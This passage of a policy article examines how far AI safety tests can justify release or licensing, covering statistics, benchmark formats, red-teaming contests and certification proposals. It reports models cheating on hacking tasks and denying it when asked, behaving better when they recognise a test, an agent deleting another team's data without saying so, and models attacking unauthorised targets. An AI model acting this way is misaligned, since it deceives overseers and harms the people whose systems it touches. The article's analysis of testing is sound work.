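The study also scored the two formats differently. A program recorded the chosen option, while another AI model judged the free answers, so the gaps mix changes in behaviour with changes in scoring. An earlier version of the study used keywords to identify refusals. Compared with an AI judge, that method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

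### What Gringras would make compulsory

The study recommends three requirements for tests before release:

1. Developers report every safety benchmark in both formats, and test the model in the full range of set-ups in which they and their customers intend to use it.
2. If a model is meant to work as an agent, they also test it in at least one scaffold that breaks questions up, such as map-reduce.
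3. Auditors trace how many of the safety-critical instructions reach the calls that do the work.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's guidance on benchmarks requires paired formats. Reporting results from both formats would take little extra work, though it suits some tests better than others. Multiple-choice questions can show whether Tarn's model can identify correct facts about nerve agents, but not whether it would write out usable instructions.

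The third requirement may be the most useful for companies that adapt models. The farm-supply company might tell its chatbot never to recommend a banned pesticide. If its software passes that instruction only to the first call, Tarn's good test results won't help. But Tarn cannot inspect every customer's software, so the customer would have to do this check.

The study has important limits. It covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not weapons or hacking. Leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities. The study's scaffolds were simple and lacked web search. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Leaving that model out reduced the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 percentage points. Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different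 model.

### What a clean result proves

Even a perfect score in the right set-up leaves room for failures, and simple statistics shows how much. Suppose a model fails in a share p of all uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

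Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would have no failures. Statisticians therefore say the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be | Failures in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
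| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be zero. But when a model has millions of users, a test with no failures must be very large to rule out thousands of failures in real use. China's main pass mark is much lower, since a model can give 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 and still pass.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. If Tarn writes 50 questions and rewords each of them 20 times, it has 1,000 tests, but the versions of one question will tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, Tarn has learned about as much as it would from 50 tests, and the limit is 6% instead of 0.3%.

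### People who look for failures

Deliberate misuse breaks the first of these assumptions. An attacker looks for the rare wording that makes the model fail, unlike a student who asks a chemistry question. Attackers try again after a refusal, change their approach, and share whatever works. The relevant failure rate is therefore the rate against the best known attack, which a random sample of questions doesn't measure.

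Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example, since FAR.AI's bypass made its low failure rate on direct requests almost meaningless.

A contest in November 2026 showed that persistent people can get models to break their rules even when most attempts fail. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 1,179 people, or about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that has worked once will probably work again.

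A test for misuse has to include people or programs that attack the model. The result shows what attackers achieved with a given amount of effort, for example that skilled testers failed to get usable nerve-agent help in 200 hours. This is useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate per 10 million uses.

### A proposal to certify failure rates

A law could turn the statistics into a formal standard for ordinary failures. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) observe that regulators demand acceptable risk but never give a number for it. They propose a two-stage certificate.

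First, a public authority decides how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs the limit applies. Levy and Perl insist that this is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and that engineers cannot make it alone. In civil aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

Second, the developer estimates the true failure rate by sampling, without needing to look inside the model:

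1. It takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. It records how confident the system is in its most favoured wrong answer for each copy.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and transforms them if they don't.
4. From the curve, it calculates how likely a random alteration is to cause a mistake.
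5. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the average plus the margin is below the authority's limit. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system, which must work despite glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real car.

The bell curve lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the margin in the last step requires many test inputs. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To keep the margin at or below a failure rate δ with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3/(2δ²) inputs. For a limit of 0.3%, that is roughly 167,000, compared with 1,000 under the simpler rule for clean tests. For aviation's limit of one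 in a billion, it is more than a billion billion. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

The method is poorly suited to language models. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the models' confidence scores often failed the bell-curve check that the formal guarantee depends on. In one comparison, the estimate was still close to an exact count, at 94.44% against 94.61%. But changes in wording can matter more than typing errors. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in phrasing.

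The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. It could therefore suit the farm-supply company's chatbot, if a regulator decided how often the chatbot may give a wrong pesticide dose and what sort of questions farmers ask. The certificate would be no use for nerve agents. The first stage seems useful even where the second doesn't work, because regulators would have to publish the limit they are willing to accept.

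### Models that recognise a test

Statistical limits also fail if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Test scenarios can contain clues, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient temptation. Gringras cites earlier research finding that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

A model can make test results misleading without recognising every test. Suppose Tarn's model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it would fail about once on average and would have a 37% chance of not failing at all. If it never failed, Tarn would report a failure rate below 0.3%, although the real rate is more than three times as high.

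How often models recognize a test is hard to measure, because a model can react to a clue without mentioning it. Anthropic listed this uncertainty among the limitations of the risk report that METR reviewed. Asking the model is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI caught all five models it examined cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

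Testers can make scenarios more realistic, check the model's written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test, or examine its internal calculations if the developer allows it. They can also compare test results with records of real use.

Cheating also distorts test results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system's files. A strict warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after at least one of the warnings tested.

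A model that recognises a safety test looks safer than it is, while one that cheats on a hacking test looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Auditors can correct for cheating by reading the transcripts, as Dreadnode did with all 1,518. Test recognition is harder to correct for because the transcript may show only good behaviour.

### Which models a mandate should cover

Models also cheat in ordinary work, some far more than others. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results for 20 models working as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

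| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large to be. Both of those models come from Google, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another from the same company. A law that let a developer test one model and apply the result to its other models could miss the worst one.

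Most of the laws and bills select models by the computation used in training. This makes sense for biological weapons or advanced hacking, where the danger depends on a model's capabilities, but less sense for cheating, since a model too weak to help with a nerve agent can still delete a customer's files. Businesses may well choose Google's Flash models, its faster and cheaper line, for large volumes of routine work.

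*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports in its headline that open-weight models fared worst. In the cheating test, however, two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which were also among the worst performers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

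A very capable model that cheats on one task in a hundred could do more damage than a weak one that cheats on most of them, and OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test when they hacked Hugging Face in July. This suggests two levels of testing duty. Developers of frontier models would run the long, expensive tests for severe harm, and any company selling a model as an agent to large numbers of customers would run a cheap test of everyday behaviour on each release.

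Evidence from real use is still too limited to replace safety tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do show what kinds of fault testers should look for, and users reported overeager behaviour far more often than cheating.

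### Whether tests are good enough to license on

Critics of approval regimes can build a strong case from this evidence. Scores change with the format and the scaffold, a model that shows no failures in testing can still fail many times in use, and models may behave better during tests. Gringras also calculated how reliably a combined score from the four benchmarks would measure a model's safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). Gringras concludes that regulators and companies should not base release decisions on a single combined score.

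That conclusion still allows licensing decisions based on tests for specific dangers, and such tests have found serious faults. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on a test of an OpenAI model before its release. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and gave the model a hacking exercise. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real systems could be affected. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

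The simulation couldn't show how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in real use, or how many of the attacks OpenAI's filters would have stopped. But AISI and OpenAI learned about the tendency before customers had the model. AISI also had reason to think the problem was not confined to simulations. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions in AISI's earlier tests on the real internet.

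One real failure proves that a model has a fault, but even a thousand passes only limit how common a fault can be. A regulator can therefore rely on tests much more confidently to hold a model back than to declare it safe. Failures still need checking, because the spoiled questions in the map-reduce experiment would have made sound models look unsafe. The developer should be able to see the transcripts and challenge the result.

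The regulator could also grant partial approval, letting Tarn offer its model to a limited group first and monitor what happens. This works only for a hosted model. If 100,000 monitored uses produced no failure, the limit on ordinary failures would drop to 0.003%, or 300 in 10 million similar uses. If the monitoring caught only half of all failures, the limit would be twice as high.
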